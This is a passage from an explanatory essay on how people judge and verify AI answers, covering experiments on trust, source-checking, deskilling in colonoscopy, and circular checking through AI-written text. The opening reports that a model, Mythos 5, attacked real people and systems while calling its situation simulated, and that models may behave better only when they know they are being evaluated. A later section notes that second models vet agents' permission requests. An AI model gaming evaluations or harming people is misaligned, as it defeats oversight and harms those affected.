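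This could mean that newer training has made the models more careful, but an artificial test can't easily rule out other explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. In the formula above, this is a disagreement about whether p has fallen or r has risen, and either change could explain a lower failure rate in tests.

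Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This rule will sometimes count against a model that correctly recognised an artificial test and would have behaved well outside it. But in July, Mythos 5 also described its situation as simulated while it was attacking real people and systems.

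## Studies of people who rely on AI for information

Most people who use AI systems decide whether to believe an answer without ever reading an audit. Experiments suggest that their impressions are worth little as evidence unless they check something outside the answer. If people believed right answers more readily than wrong ones, their trust would be a rough form of verification, and the council could treat the clerk's impression of the adviser as evidence.

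### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which users don't normally see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the model's explanations. Across two experiments, 301 people each read answers to 40 questions, mostly on subjects they knew little about, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured

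discrimination = P(a random right answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one)

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

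The second experiment varied the length and wording of GPT-3.5's explanations. The shortest had a median of 9 words and stated only the answer and the model's confidence level. The longest had a median of 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

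Wording made more difference. People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at spotting its mistakes. This was a simulation using selected results, and nobody tested a system that matched its wording to its confidence.

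The participants' own answers did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right on 33% of the questions and the model was right on 39%. A council that knew the 1% figure was doubtful could at least postpone building the houses and measure the river. However, these models are old, and the method works only where a model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which nobody has shown for extreme floods.

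*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links to sources help people judge when to rely on an AI system's answers. In the study, 308 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI assistant called Theta got half of the questions wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

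| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that approval is a poor guide to accuracy. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

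Even with sources, people's acceptance of an answer was weak evidence that it was right. They accepted 73% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so Goldman's likelihood ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is only about 1.1.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

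### How often people check

Of the 308 people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened one every time they could. When the AI system, Theta, was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer only 37% of the time, even though the sources were mostly accurate. Those who ignored the sources on offer got it right 24% of the time. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. Participants earned the same amount whether their answers were right or wrong, so they had little reason to try harder.

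People browsing the web for their own purposes also seem to open few sources. Pew Research Center found that 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025 produced an AI summary, and that 88% of these summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of searches with a summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those searches and in 15% of searches without a summary. Many searches are too trivial to need checking, and searches that produce summaries may differ from the rest, so these figures don't show how many necessary checks people skipped.

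Expertise and a reason to do well don't guarantee that people will catch errors either. In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks, with or without GPT-4. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard Business School, 2026) reports that on tasks suited to GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. Another task required consultants to reconcile a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes, and GPT-4 tended to miss the decisive clue.

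| Group | Correct on the task that GPT-4 handled badly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and a short training in writing prompts | 60.0% |

On average, the two groups with GPT-4 did 19 percentage points worse than the group without it. The consultants could evidently do the task, since most of those without AI got it right, but many of those with GPT-4 trusted its analysis instead. The training may have made this worse by making them more confident in the tool. GPT-4 is now obsolete and newer models might well find the clue, so the 19-point figure is out of date. People using newer models may still face the consultants' problem, which was that they had no indication of which of the two tasks GPT-4 would get wrong.

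People's own accounts suggest that they check much more. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least sometimes. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of respondents said they always verified factual content, and only 8.5% said they rarely verified anything. But in a British survey described in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), only about one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links.

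Self-reports can't show how often people check or whether their checks find anything. Suppose 75% of users check one answer in 20, the rest check none, and each check has a 50% chance of catching an error. The first group could truthfully say that they check sometimes, but if everyone asks the same number of questions, users together will catch fewer than 2% of the errors. People may also remember the times they checked more easily than the times they didn't. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that respondents reported checking to a moderate degree, but not consistently or systematically.

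*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to AI errors. Nearly all of the experiments measured whether people relied on the AI's answer, but few directly measured whether people doubted or checked it. Reliance alone doesn't show whether people doubted or checked an answer, since someone can doubt it and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error.

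The review also found that general warnings have little effect. Medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't see it. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A notice that the flood adviser "may be unreliable where people have recently altered the valley" would therefore probably help the council more than a general disclaimer, but somebody would first have to discover that weakness.

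### Losing the ability to check

A person can catch an AI system's mistakes only with some independent knowledge or skill. If people stop practising because the system does the work, they may lose that skill. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists look for growths in the bowel. Some now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and researchers can measure how well the same doctors find growths without it.

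In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported results from four Polish centres that had introduced such a system (summarised in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, either in the three months before the system arrived or in the three months after, when they were using AI for other patients. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the system arrived and 22.4% of those after. The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

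The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the earlier and later patients differed, that it is unclear how the centres chose which patients had colonoscopies without AI, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. However, the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a general trend could explain the result.

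A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

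| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after in either group. Both studies report odds ratios, which divide the odds of finding a growth afterwards by the odds beforehand. The Polish ratio was 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89, and the ratio for Norway's experienced doctors was 0.93, with a range of 0.76 to 1.12. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because a true ratio of 0.8 would fit both. The Norwegian range is even compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

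The designs also differed, in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

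A third study followed 53 endoscopists for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who already had high detection rates kept improving in procedures without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. *Reply to Henry and East* reports no evidence of lost skill but describes the existing studies as too varied for definite conclusions. That seems right. The Polish result is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance but does not establish that AI reduces their skill.

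Spotting growths on a screen is also quite different from judging a claim about a river. To measure the effect on its own engineer, the town could have the engineer estimate the river's height before some storms without seeing the adviser's forecast. Comparing those estimates with the gauge readings would show whether they were getting worse, and making them would keep the engineer in practice.

All these doctors had learned their skill, or at least begun to, without AI. People who use AI from the start may never learn to judge its answers, but these studies can't show whether that happens.

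### Checking AI answers with AI

Checking takes time, and AI may increase how much checking people have to do. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that as AI systems write more code, the bottleneck in making software is moving from writing code to supervising those systems. Kelley and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which knowledge workers said lack of time limited their ability to think critically at work. If checking becomes the slow part of a job, people have a strong reason to give the checking to AI too.

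This can make checking circular. Suppose the clerk doubts the adviser's figure of 1% for the meadow and searches the web. An AI summary at the top of the page gives the same figure. It cites a property website, where another AI system wrote the text from the adviser's published forecast. The clerk then asks a second assistant, which finds the same website. The summary, the website and the second assistant all repeat the adviser's forecast, so they add no evidence for it, even though they look like three separate confirmations.

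In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants who highly trusted a chatbot checked its answers by asking the same chatbot. Participants mainly judged an answer by whether different sources agreed, which is sensible only if the sources are really different. They also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

There is little evidence about how often people check an AI system's answers against text that AI also wrote. In *When Should I Trust This?*, the most common ways of checking were looking online, reading the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users had said. Any of these can lead to AI-written text. Pew's figure of 18% is a rough estimate of how often Google search results began with such text in March 2025, but searches made to check a chatbot may differ from other searches. Surveys can't show how often this happens, because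 people often don't know whether AI wrote the page they consulted.

Professionals face the same problem. As described earlier, outside researchers investigating OpenAI's agents delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, and Anthropic said it missed one of its own incidents because it relied on an AI agent. Lumbroso observes that when coding agents ask permission to run a command, a second model increasingly vets the request, or a person sees only a summary of the reasons for it. A person can approve such a request without understanding it, so a record of approvals is weak evidence that anybody checked the work.

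Lumbroso proposes that every important choice a system makes should come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. The evidence that this works is a few examples, mostly from Lumbroso's own projects, which Lumbroso presents only as illustrations. Still, such a statement could help the clerk escape the circle. If the adviser wrote that its estimate would be higher without the marsh above the mill, the clerk could use AI to find the marsh on a map and then go to see whether it was still there. Hardwig's chain of reliance would then end with someone who had evidence, even though AI had supplied most of the links.
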